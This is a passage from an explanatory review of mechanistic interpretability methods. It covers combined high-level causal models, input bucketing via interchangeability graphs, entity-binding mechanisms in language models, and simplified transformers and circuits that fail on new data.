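The test also misses swaps between inputs from different regions. At λ = 0.8, only four of the ten pairs in the example lie within a single region. The other six, such as A with E, don't affect the score. This is hard to avoid, since a source from another region has no value for the variable that the base uses. But it means that the more finely a researcher divides the input space, the fewer swaps are used to test the combined model. With two regions of equal size, about half of all swaps go untested.

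### Addition at layer 7, logic at layer 10

Pîslar and colleagues ran the search on layer 7 of the addition network with thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, combining models worked better than using one alone. For example, the X + Y model combined with the model for X or the model for Y covered more inputs than the X + Y model by itself, and the combination of all the candidates did best. Combinations no longer had this advantage at 0.8.

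Their other task is Boolean logic. The network receives a formula such as "not (not X and Y)", with truth values in place of X and Y, and predicts whether it is true. A "not" can precede any or all of the whole formula, X and Y, and either "and" or "or" joins the two sides, which gives 64 possible inputs. One natural method evaluates the inside of the brackets and then applies the outer "not". The other uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inwards, turning the example into "X or not Y". Pîslar and colleagues wrote one candidate for each quantity that either method would use, 12 besides the trivial model, and examined layer 10, where the candidates' scores begin to differ.

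At perfect faithfulness, single candidates covered at most half of the inputs. Combining the candidate for the operator on X (either "not" or nothing) with the candidate for X after that operator covered 75%. Combining the candidate for the operator on X with the candidate for the value of X after both its own operator and the outer one covered 88%. At a faithfulness threshold of 0.8, each single candidate covered all of the inputs.

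Those percentages look less impressive next to a baseline that the paper doesn't include. Suppose an alignment picks a site that later layers ignore, so that no swap changes the network's output. In half of the 64 formulas, the Y side alone determines the answer, because "and" with a false Y side is false and "or" with a true Y side is true. For these 32 inputs, the high-level model also predicts that swapping the X side changes nothing, so it agrees with the network on every swap among them even though the site is useless. A second useless site, aligned with the operator on X, can cover 16 of the remaining 32 inputs, those with "not" in front of X, because replacing one "not" with another also changes nothing. Together, the two useless sites cover 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%.

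So useless sites could match the reported 50% and 75%, but not the 88%. The real alignments do better than useless sites over the full set of inputs, where they all pass at least 80% of swaps and a site with no effect would pass just under 75% at best. But coverage at perfect faithfulness is a poor way to show this. A better measure would count only swaps that should change the output, since a useless site fails all of them.

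The baseline is lower for addition, where a useless site aligned with X can cover only the 100 of 1,000 inputs that share the same X. But adding candidates strengthens the combined model whether or not any of them describes the network. Six useless sites, one for each non-trivial candidate, could together cover 488 inputs at perfect faithfulness.

### Anchors: the same trade-off for outputs

An older method for explaining classifiers has a similar pair of measures. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a single prediction with a rule that is nearly sufficient for it. If a classifier calls "This movie is not bad" a positive review, the rule might be that any sentence with both "not" and "bad" in it gets a positive label. For a rule A that explains the prediction on an input x,

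precision(A) = share of the inputs satisfying A that get the same prediction as x

coverage(A) = share of all inputs that satisfy A

where the inputs are variations on x. The search looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is, with high probability, at least 0.95.

Precision corresponds to faithfulness and coverage to strength. Anchors also have a trivial version, a rule that matches only x. This rule is always valid, but it covers too little to be of much use. Combining rules also helps here. A typical rule covers few inputs, but Ribeiro and colleagues found that ten well-chosen rules could together cover about half.

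Anchors describe only a classifier's outputs, not how it gets from "not bad" to "positive". Combined models are hypotheses about the steps in between. But each anchor includes a description of its own domain in words that a reader can check. In a study with 26 users, those who had seen one anchor for a classifier predicted its behaviour on new inputs with 93 to 100% precision, depending on the task, and mostly knew when to answer "I don't know". After one explanation of a more common type, which assigns a weight to each part of the input, precision ranged from 57.5 to 98.1%.

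Pîslar and colleagues' regions are just lists of inputs. The division by the size of X was an illustration, and they don't report what the prompts in a real region have in common. Without a rule for which prompts belong to each region, nobody can tell which high-level model applies to a prompt outside the lists, such as "11+4+6=". The lists are also long for something meant to simplify. Recording which of seven models applies to each of 1,000 prompts can take about 2,800 bits, while recording the rule "X is at most 3" takes only a few bits.

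### Regions chosen after the fact

Pîslar and colleagues tried every swap, so their claim that a candidate works on a given list of inputs has no sampling error. Their more interesting claim, that the network really computes differently in different regions, remains uncertain because they drew the regions from the swap results and then used the same results to measure how well the candidates do inside them. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping. Its example is a study that finds no overall effect on a group of neurons, then splits them by their initial activity and finds that the quiet ones became more active. Random fluctuation alone can produce that pattern. Pîslar and colleagues may also have fitted the alignments on up to a quarter of the swaps they used to score the regions.

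The most direct safeguard is to find the regions using 500 of the prompts, state a rule for which prompts belong in each region, and test the rule on the other 500. Puyin and colleagues do something close to this by training a classifier to assign unseen inputs to regions. Writing down the candidates and the expected regions before running any swaps would also help.

Repeating the analysis on random networks helps check whether a combined model fits only because there were so many candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analysis reported brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper argues that a spurious explanation is more likely to fit when the set of possible explanations is larger and more complex, and it recommends running the same analysis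 on networks with randomised weights. For combined models, that would mean repeating the whole procedure on each randomised network, from the alignment search to the division into regions. If the trained network yields a stronger combined model than each of 20 randomised ones, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

Larger tasks reintroduce sampling error. The prompts in *All for One* use numbers from 0 to 100, which allows over a million sums of three numbers and about a trillion swaps, so researchers can test only a sample. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) calculates margins of error for such samples. With 1,000 randomly drawn swaps, a simple 95% margin on IIA is plus or minus 4.3 percentage points. If a researcher tests 12 candidates and reports the best, a standard correction widens the margin only modestly, to 5.6 points. There are far too many possible regions for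 this correction to be practical when choosing among them, so the practical approach is to test the chosen regions on fresh swaps.

Those fresh swaps also need to be the kind the explanation is supposed to cover. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a reduced version that keeps half the units in one layer. The two agreed on 99% of tests when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on 69% when the chance was 50%.

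## Finding the inputs on which an explanation holds: who did what in a list of sentences

Pîslar and colleagues' regions are only lists of inputs. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Puyin and colleagues try to turn such a list into a rule. They look for a group of inputs on which one high-level model passes nearly every swap, then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

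Their main test uses Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. Each prompt contains ten sentences like "John fills a cup with beer", all with different people, containers and liquids, and ends with a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The network answers more than 98% of these questions correctly. To do so, it has to track which person goes with which container, a task researchers call binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2024) found vectors in language models' activations, called binding IDs, that tie an entity to its attributes. Later studies proposed that the network retrieves the answer by its position in the list.

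### Looking a name up by its place in the list

The positional hypothesis is a high-level model with one intermediate variable, P, the position of the sentence that the question is about. Puyin and colleagues number the positions from 0 to 9. The high-level model looks up sentence P and returns the person, container or liquid that the question asks for.

Suppose the first three sentences of the base prompt are about John and the cup, Mary and the jar, and Bob and the bowl, in that order, and the question is who filled the bowl. P is 2 and the answer is Bob. The source prompt names other people, and its question is about its first sentence, so its P is 0. If the swapped activations carry P, the network should now answer "John", which is not the correct answer to either prompt.

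Puyin and colleagues first discard every prompt that the network answers wrongly, so a failed swap counts against the explanation and can't be attributed to an error the network was already making. They swap the whole residual-stream vector at layer 15 and the last token of the prompt, without learning a rotation. Swaps succeed often when the question concerns the start or end of the list and much less often when it concerns the middle, so a plot of success against position is U-shaped.

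### From swaps to a graph

In the next step, Puyin and colleagues ignore positions. They take 512 correctly answered prompts and try all 261,632 swaps between two of them. They then draw an "interchangeability graph," in which each prompt is a point and a line links two prompts if the swap works in both directions. The graph's density is the share of pairs that are linked.

A set of prompts in which every pair has a link is a clique. On a clique, the high-level model passes every test. A quasi-clique is a set in which the share of linked pairs reaches some threshold below 100%. Here is an invented graph with five prompts:

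| Prompt | Linked to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 5 | 4 |

Six of the ten possible pairs are linked, so the density is 60%. The largest cliques have three members: prompts 1, 2 and 3, and prompts 1, 2 and 4. Prompts 1 to 4 together are not a clique, because 3 and 4 are not linked. Five of their six pairs (83%) are linked, so they form a quasi-clique at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

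Puyin and colleagues use a threshold of 0.98, which is strict for small groups. A group needs at least 11 members before it can contain a single failed pair. A group of 200 can contain up to 398 failed pairs out of 19,900.

No known algorithm finds the largest clique quickly in every graph, so the search is approximate. It starts separately from each of the ten prompts with the most links. At each step it adds the prompt that keeps the density highest, and it stops when adding any remaining prompt would push the density below 0.98. The largest group from the ten attempts becomes a "target bucket". The search can then repeat on the remaining prompts, and any left at the end go into an "other" bucket.

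The idea of looking for cliques goes back to Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They made about 7 million swaps at one location in BERT, on sentence pairs that differ in one word, and found four groups on which the network behaved like a short program for entailment and negation. The largest group contained only 98 of the roughly 2,600 pairs in the dataset. But if swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been less than one hundred-millionth. Their greedy search may have missed larger groups.

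### Four positions out of ten

Only 24% of pairs in the graph for the positional hypothesis have a link. The target bucket consists mostly of prompts that ask about positions 0, 1, 2 and 9, and the other bucket of prompts that ask about positions 3 to 8. The search had no access to the positions, so it found the U-shape from the pattern of successful swaps alone.

As with the Boolean formulas, a site with no effect on the output gives a baseline for the 24%. Such a site passes whenever the hypothesis predicts no change, which here means that base and source ask about the same position. If questions are spread evenly over the ten positions, that is 10% of pairs. If all pairs within the bucket (positions 0, 1, 2 and 9) have a link, and elsewhere only pairs with the same position do, the total is 16% + 6% = 22% of pairs, close to what Puyin and colleagues measured. So the hypothesis seems to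 hold almost nowhere outside the bucket, except where it predicts no change. Inside the bucket the result is convincing, since a site with no effect would link only about a quarter of those pairs.

To turn the bucket into a rule, Puyin and colleagues trained two classifiers. One sees only the position that the question is about, and learns to accept 0, 1, 2 and 9. The other sees features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. Each classifier sorts unseen prompts, and swaps among the prompts it accepts test whether the hypothesis really holds there:

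| Classifier's input | Successful swaps (IIA) | Pairs that succeed in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Queried position | 90% | 81% |
| Internal features | 98% | 97% |

The columns are consistent with each other. If swaps in the two directions fail independently, a 90% success rate means that 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of pairs have a link.

Puyin and colleagues conclude that the network's activations mark the boundary between the buckets better than the position does. This is plausible, since two prompts can ask about the same position and still differ in how clearly the network represents it. But accuracy alone doesn't show which classifier is better, because a classifier can raise its score by accepting fewer prompts. The same trade-off between faithfulness and strength arises with combined models. In the extreme case, a classifier that accepted only questions about position 0 would score close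 to 100% without testing anything.

The position rule's one advantage is that a reader can apply it by looking at the prompt, whereas the feature-based classifier requires running the network and an autoencoder first. The extra computation would hardly matter for an automatic warning that an explanation doesn't apply.

### What happens in the middle of the list

The network still answers questions about positions 3 to 8 correctly, so it must be using something besides a clean position signal. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already identified what else it uses in *Mixing Mechanisms*, by designing pairs of prompts on which different retrieval methods lead to different answers.

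They propose three mechanisms. The positional mechanism is the hypothesis above. In the lexical mechanism, the network carries forward the word in the question, such as "Sue", and finds the item that belongs with it. In the reflexive mechanism, it carries a pointer to the answer itself and looks for that word in the text.

A pair of prompts in their style shows how a swap distinguishes the three. In the base prompt, John fills a cup, Mary a jar, Bob a bowl and Sue a mug, in that order, and the question is what Sue fills. In the source prompt, Mary fills the cup, John the bowl, Bob the jar and Sue the mug, and the question is what John fills.

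| What the swap carries over | Network's answer on the base |
|---|---|
| Position: second sentence | Jar |
| Word in the question: John | Cup |
| Pointer to the answer: bowl | Bowl |
| Nothing | Mug |

Transformers need the reflexive mechanism because attention only carries information from earlier words to later ones. In "Sue fills the mug", the vector for "Sue" can't contain anything about the mug, because "mug" comes later. To answer "Who fills the mug?", the network can't find Sue by searching for a name labelled "mug". Instead, it can copy a pointer to Sue onto the word "mug" and retrieve it from there when the question mentions the mug.

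In the example, an answer of "bowl" could also mean that the swap carried over the finished answer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that its answer appeared nowhere in the base. After a swap at the usual layer, the network did not give the source's answer, as expected if the swap carried over a pointer whose target was missing from the base. After a swap one layer later, the network gave the source's answer because it had already retrieved it by that layer.

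With 20 sentences in the list, the positional mechanism controls the output at the two ends but accounts for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers there match none of the three mechanisms exactly but are close to the swapped position, which suggests that the network represents position only roughly. The reflexive mechanism compensates most for this imprecision when the question asks for the first item in a sentence, and the lexical mechanism does when it asks for the last. Both contribute when it asks for an item in between.

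Earlier studies had good evidence for the positional hypothesis, but the strongest came from lists of two or three items, which have at most one item in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the length from 3 to 20 items and found that the positional mechanism gets steadily worse at middle positions as the list grows. The pattern stayed largely the same when they padded the shorter lists with filler text to match the length of the longest, so the number of items matters more than the amount of text.

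### One formula for three mechanisms

The combined models for adding three numbers give each input to a single high-level model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead let all three mechanisms contribute to every answer. Say that a swap makes the positional mechanism point to sentence p, the lexical one to sentence l and the reflexive one to sentence r. The item in sentence i then gets the score

score(i) = w × bell(i; p, σ(p)) + [a(l) if i = l] + [b(r) if i = r]

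Here bell is a normal curve centred on p. Its width σ(p) varies with position, so the signal can be sharp at the ends of the list and blurred in the middle. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to the score of only one sentence. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For a list of 20 sentences, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers: w, three for the width of the curve, and 20 each for a and b.

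There are 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. For each one, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made 150 swaps in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and averaged the network's probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations, used half of the rest to tune it, and tested it on the other half. The scores below measure how similar the predicted and actual probabilities are, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match:

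| Model | Asks for first item | Asks for middle item | Asks for last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| All answers equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

In the paper's main comparison, the full model averages 0.95 and the older positional hypothesis averages 0.44, which is worse than treating all answers as equally likely. The comparison is a little unfair to the older hypothesis, because its exact version puts all its probability on one sentence and the measure penalizes it heavily for being one sentence off. Allowing the position to blur raises the average to 0.76 without any new mechanism. Adding the lexical and reflexive terms raises it to 0.95.

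The 0.95 also describes averages over 150 prompts. The formula predicts how often the network will give each answer when the three mechanisms point to particular places, but its prediction for a single prompt could be much further off. The formula also leaves out some interactions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues observed. For instance, the lexical signal is stronger when it points close to the positional signal's target, and weaker when it points close to the reflexive signal's target. The formula can't reproduce this because it adds separate terms, yet it comes within 0.02 of a version that uses the network's own positional signal in place of the curve.

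On an ordinary prompt, without a swap, all three mechanisms point to the same sentence, so the model can answer correctly even when its information about position is quite vague. Behaviour alone therefore could not have distinguished the hypotheses.

### Longer texts and newer networks

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested two of these models on all ten binding tasks, and the pattern appeared there too. Varying the wording of the sentences made no visible difference, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler between them, the lexical mechanism had weakened and positional information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first item. A rule that accepts positions 0, 1, 2 and 9 would probably need to change for prompts with this much filler.

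The rule may also fail for other networks. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the swaps on 22 models and found that the balance between mechanisms depends on how a network encodes word order. Attention does not encode order by itself, so most transformers rotate the vectors that attention compares, using an angle that depends on each token's position. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen use the same rotation scheme in every layer. Many newer networks, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, vary it from layer to layer, and some omit it in the layers that can attend to the whole text.

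The positional mechanism explained more answers than either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism in all 13 models of the older design, but in none of the nine newer ones. Its share of the answers that one of the three mechanisms explained ranged from 65% in the largest Qwen 2.5 model to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4. These models differ in many other ways too, so Enouen and Galhotra compared small networks that share a training recipe. Leaving position out of the layers that see the whole text lowered the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones from 0.30 to 0.14. Restricting some layers to nearby text while keeping position in every layer did not lower the ratio.

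This led to the prediction that a network that relies less on position should have more trouble telling similar items apart. Enouen and Galhotra hid four entries in a long text, each under a four-word label, and asked for one of them. When the labels shared two words, the older design found the right entry 85% of the time and the newer one 57%. When the task was to return several values stored under one label, the newer design scored 81% and the older one 35%. A simplified model fitted to lists of 20 short items had correctly suggested where each design would fail on texts of thousands of words.

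Other researchers describe binding with different variables. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes a grid with one index for the entity and another for the relation, so that the model can answer a question about where someone comes from by reading a single cell. *Slot Machines* (2026) finds separate slots for the current entity and the previous one, and finds that the model can use the previous entity's slot only in limited ways. Models such as Claude Opus 4.5 succeed on a task that exposes this restriction, which suggests that they also bind in some other way. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, study the comparison that attention makes between two tokens and find small subspaces that carry binding. These accounts cover different kinds of text and different parts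 of the network, so they may well be compatible, but nobody has yet mapped the inputs on which each one holds.

### Building a formula from its output

Bucketing can also help improve a hypothesis. Puyin and colleagues show this with a version of GPT-2 small trained to predict whether a formula is true of six input tokens. The formula is (A and B) or C, where A means that the third and fifth tokens differ, B that the first and sixth differ, and C that the second and fourth match. The network learned only from inputs and answers, so it could equally well have computed (A or C) and (B or C), which is true in exactly the same cases.

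The researchers began with a hypothesis that contained only a variable for the final answer. Distributed alignment search found this variable near the end of the network, as expected, but also at an earlier site with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. Bucketing the inputs at that site produced a target bucket, where "A and B" was false, and another where it was true.

When "A and B" is false, the answer depends only on C. A site that carries only C can therefore give the same test results as one that carries the whole answer, as long as the test stays within that bucket. The 78% supports the reading that this site carries only C. If it does, a swap fails when C is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "A and B". With each condition true half the time, that happens in 1/2 × 3/8 of swaps, or 19%, which would leave an IIA of 81%, close to the 78%.

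"A and B" therefore became a separate variable. The search found an almost perfect alignment for it at one site and a partial alignment at an earlier one. Bucketing the inputs at the earlier site separated out those where A is false. This completed the hierarchy, in which the network computes "A and B" and then combines the result with C. A separate search found C and A at the two sites where bucketing had suggested a missing variable. The near-perfect alignment for "A and B" is also evidence against the alternative formula, which never computes that quantity separately.

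Puyin and colleagues describe this as recovering the hypothesis from scratch. They did recover the high-level model that way, but they already knew the truth values of A, B and C for every input, and one of their two classifiers used those values to predict an input's bucket. With an unfamiliar computation, someone would have to compare the two groups of inputs and work out which property separates them.

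The first bucket also illustrates an objection to this approach. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a system with two quantities that are equal on every allowed input, only one of which affects the output. A high-level model that treats the wrong quantity as the cause can still pass as a valid abstraction. One commenter replied that an explanation should include the condition under which it holds, in this case that the two quantities are equal. The post's author answered that this makes the predictions correct but not the explanation. In the logic task, both are partly right. The explanation "this site carries the answer" correctly predicts the result of every swap within the bucket, but the site actually carries C, which only inputs from outside the bucket revealed.

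### A high score within one language

The last experiment is about how Llama-3.1-8B represents facts about cities. Given "People in Paris speak", the network continues with "French". The hypothesis is that part of the vector at the city's name carries the city's language separately from its other attributes.

The test comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). If the swapped part carries language, moving it from Tokyo to Paris should make the network answer "Japanese" when asked about the language of Paris, but leave its answer to "Paris is in the continent of" unchanged. Their method, MDAS, is distributed alignment search trained on both goals at once. They warn that a perfect score may be impossible, because a network need not store two attributes separately. Language and country seem unlikely to be stored separately, since the country largely determines the language.

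Puyin and colleagues applied MDAS at layer 14 and gave language questions five times the weight of questions about other attributes. IIA on new examples was still only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs in the graph were linked. Bucketing then produced two clean groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Swaps among the remaining cities mostly failed. A classifier using internal features predicted a city's bucket with 90% accuracy. Puyin and colleagues conclude that MDAS separated language from the other attributes only by reducing it to a few coarse clusters.

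The 98% is much weaker evidence than the same figure for binding. Within the English bucket, base and source always have the same language, so the hypothesis predicts that no swap will change the answer. A site with no effect on the output would therefore score 100%. It would also fail on every swap between languages and fully meet the goal of leaving other attributes unchanged. Same-language pairs could also explain the density of 10%. If a quarter of the cities were English-speaking and 15% were Spanish-speaking, pairs within those two groups alone would make up 8.5% of all pairs. The classifier doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it shows only that the network's activations differ between English-speaking cities and others, which they must for the network to answer correctly.

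So the results are equally consistent with a subspace that carries coarse information about language and one that carries none. The target bucket in the second round of the logic task has the same problem. If A is false, "A and B" is false too, so swapping it should never change anything. In that task, the separate search for A provides the missing evidence.

Geiger and colleagues guarded against this in 2021 by accepting a clique only if it contained at least one swap that should change the output. Neither language bucket would pass this test. Requiring only one such swap is still a weak condition, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has a stronger one. In its version of the city task, half of the swaps should change the output and half should not, so a site with no effect can't score much above 50%. Requiring a similar balance within each bucket would have kept the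 positional result and rejected the English and Spanish ones.

### What bucketing needs in advance

Puyin and colleagues name two main limits. First, someone has to supply the task and a candidate high-level model before bucketing can begin. They compare the method to a structured search for a program and don't present it as a general way of interpreting networks. Second, nearly all of their hypotheses have a single intermediate variable. When several variables interact, each with its own small errors, two inputs are less likely to pass every swap in both directions, so there may be no large bucket to find.

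Testing twice as many prompts also takes four times as many swaps, and a richer task needs more prompts to cover its variety. The method discards wrong answers at the start, so it can't show how the network arrives at its mistakes.

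## Simplified transformers that match on familiar data and fail on new data

Puyin and colleagues tested their buckets on unseen prompts, but those prompts came from the same template as the ones used to make the buckets. People often want an explanation to predict what a network will do on kinds of input nobody has tried, which is harder. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024) is the classic demonstration that a simplified model can fail at this. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues simplified small transformers with standard interpretability tools and compared each simplified version with its original, first on familiar data and then on data from a different source (out of distribution).

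### Matching twenty kinds of bracket

Friedman and colleagues' main task uses Dyck languages, which consist of balanced strings of brackets. Each closing bracket must have the same type as the most recent bracket that is still open, so "([]{})" belongs to the language and "([)]" doesn't. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open. They used 20 types of bracket and depths up to 10. Their transformer had two layers, one attention head per layer and vectors of 32 numbers. They trained it on 200,000 strings, then scored it on closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening brackets they match.

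A short algorithm can predict the correct closing bracket. The first layer's head averages over the symbols so far, counting 1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, which gives the depth divided by the number of symbols. The feed-forward part turns this result into a marker for depth. The second layer's head then attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After "([]", the depth is 1. The "[" was at depth 2, so the head attends to "(" instead, and the network predicts ")". Plots of the trained network's activations suggest that it does something close to this.

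To find the right bracket, the head computes a vector called a query for the current position and another called a key for each position it can attend to. The larger the dot product of a position's key with the query, the more attention that position gets. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways. Projection keeps only the part of each key and query that lies along the few directions where these vectors are largest. They found these directions by singular value decomposition of the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings. Clustering sorts the keys and queries from such a sample into groups and replaces every vector with the centre of the nearest group. One-hot attention leaves the vectors unchanged and gives all the attention to the position with the largest dot product, so it needs no sample.

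| Test strings | Original network | Projection or clustering | One-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pattern of opening and closing, new bracket types | Perfect | Close match; four dimensions give nearly 100% identical predictions | Close match |
| New pattern, familiar depths | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse match | Close match |
| Depths beyond 10 | About 75% correct | Worse match; with eight dimensions, poor at depths 11 and 12 | Slightly more accurate than the original |

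The network handled depths 11 and 12, but its eight-dimensional version (middle column) did not, so anyone using the simplified version to forecast the network's behaviour would have predicted failures that did not occur. This is surprising because, in textbook theory, a simpler model should generalise better, since it has less room to memorise. One-hot attention has the opposite problem and can make the network look more accurate than it is. At great depths the network sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but spreads too much over the others, and one-hot attention removes that weakness.

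The first row overstates how well the simplified models do on ordinary data. Long patterns almost never repeat, so the strings with familiar patterns are short, with at most 30 symbols, and easier. Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh strings from the training distribution. Nearly all of these had new patterns, and the results were almost identical to those for new patterns longer than 32 symbols. A simplification that failed on new patterns therefore also failed on ordinary data. Only the test with greater depths uses a different kind of string from those in the training distribution.

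### Small directions that matter

Friedman and colleagues found that the simplified versions mostly preserve whether a bracket's depth is odd or even but lose finer detail. This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical attention head whose keys each contain two numbers. The first number is 3 at even depths and −3 at odd depths. The second is 1 at depths 1 and 2, and −1 at depths 3 and 4. The query for a closing bracket equals the key of its matching opening bracket.

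Suppose the familiar strings never go beyond depth 2. The squares of the first number are then nine times those of the second, so a projection to one dimension keeps the first number and drops the second. The simplified head still matches every closing bracket to its opening bracket, because the first number shows whether a depth is odd or even, which is enough to tell depth 1 from depth 2. In a new string with four open brackets, the next closing bracket matches the one at depth 4 and has the query (3, −1).

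| Open bracket | Key | Score with both numbers | Score with the first only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | (−3, 1) | −10 | −9 |
| Depth 2 | (3, 1) | 8 | 9 |
| Depth 3 | (−3, −1) | −8 | −9 |
| Depth 4 | (3, −1) | 10 | 9 |

The full head puts 88% of its attention on the right bracket, while the simplified head splits its attention evenly between depths 2 and 4. Refitting the projection on strings with all four depths wouldn't help, because the first number would still be larger.

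Real networks also represent some features with much more variance than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to detect an easy property of its input and a hard one, and detected both perfectly on held-out data. The easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the highest-variance directions showed only the easy property, although the network relied on both in the same way.

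New data can also shift the directions that a network uses most. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure the distance Δ between the subspace an explanation keeps and the subspace of the same size that carries the most activity on the new data. They prove that

(γ / 2) × Δ² ≤ extra error ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d) / 2) × Δ²

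The extra error is how much worse the explanation's subspace reconstructs the new activations than the best subspace of the same size does. λ₁ and λ_d are the amounts of activity along the most and least active directions, and γ is the difference in activity between the least active direction in the best subspace and the most active direction outside it. Lim and colleagues can remove most of the extra error in seconds with about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new source.

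The bound concerns reconstruction, and good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a simplified head will work. The invented head's most active direction is the same for both sets of strings, so Δ and the extra error are both zero, yet the simplified head fails. Lim and colleagues had a related problem when they adapted a sparse substitute for part of GPT-2. Rotating it onto the right subspace lowered its causal faithfulness score from 0.74 to 0.44, and the score rose to 0.96 only after they also refitted the individual directions.

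### From Java to Go

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on a more practical task. They trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then tried them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and checked whether the simplified network made the same prediction in cases where the original was right. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages, but it was not visibly lower on Java with deeper nesting. In code that people write, brackets appear alongside other clues, which may make one head's precision less important.

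The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. The gap was especially clear for one head. When this head kept only 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on a new language. It appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps the network copy what came next. The network seems to use more of this head's dimensions on unfamiliar code than on Java.

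Another test used networks that translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. There was no visible gap on instructions that combined other words with a verb seen only on its own in training, and there was a small gap on longer sequences. These gaps are common, but they don't always appear.

### Who got the drink

Projection and clustering throw away part of a network's activations. A circuit can keep the right parts and still come with a wrong account of what they do. The best-known example is the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 continues with "Mary", the indirect object. The published algorithm has three steps:

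1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. The inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the prompt and steer attention away from John. The name movers then copy the name that still attracts attention. Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations and measured how far Mary's score exceeded John's. The circuit kept 87% of the full network's margin.

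That figure is an average over prompts from 15 templates, and Wang and colleagues themselves reported that the circuit failed their hardest tests. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) later examined a million random pairs of inputs for this circuit and two others, and reported that for all three, the worst match between circuit and network was far worse than the average match.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose prompts on which the algorithm itself should fail. In one variant, a short sentence about Mary being happy comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. Both names then occur twice, so step 2 leaves nothing to output. A longer variant mentions Mary three times. GPT-2 still favours Mary in both, though by a smaller margin. On similar prompts, however, Wang and colleagues found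 that it preferred the wrong name 23% of the time.

| Prompt | GPT-2's margin | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Both twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperforms the whole network on the new prompts, but this is an artefact of the test. In the original prompts, only the second "John" repeats an earlier name, so the circuit includes a path into its duplicate-detecting heads from that word alone. The test cuts off everything outside the circuit, including the second "Mary" in the new prompts. The circuit therefore detects only John as a repeat, which reveals the answer. In the intact network, one of the inhibition heads attends about equally to both repeated names.

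Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads and all the old connections, plus ten new connections for each extra mention of Mary. With these connections, the circuit recovers a little over three quarters of GPT-2's margin.

The published algorithm identified the right components but was wrong that the network removes every repeated name. A better guess is that each repetition penalizes a name by some amount, and the network picks the name with the smaller penalty. Two inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" even when "Mary" also repeats, which would give "John" the larger penalty and favor the correct answer, "Mary". GPT-2 also does better when "Mary" comes first, which the published algorithm does not account for. The two descriptions give the same answers on the original prompts, so comparing answers on those prompts could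 not have distinguished them.

### When an explanation carries over

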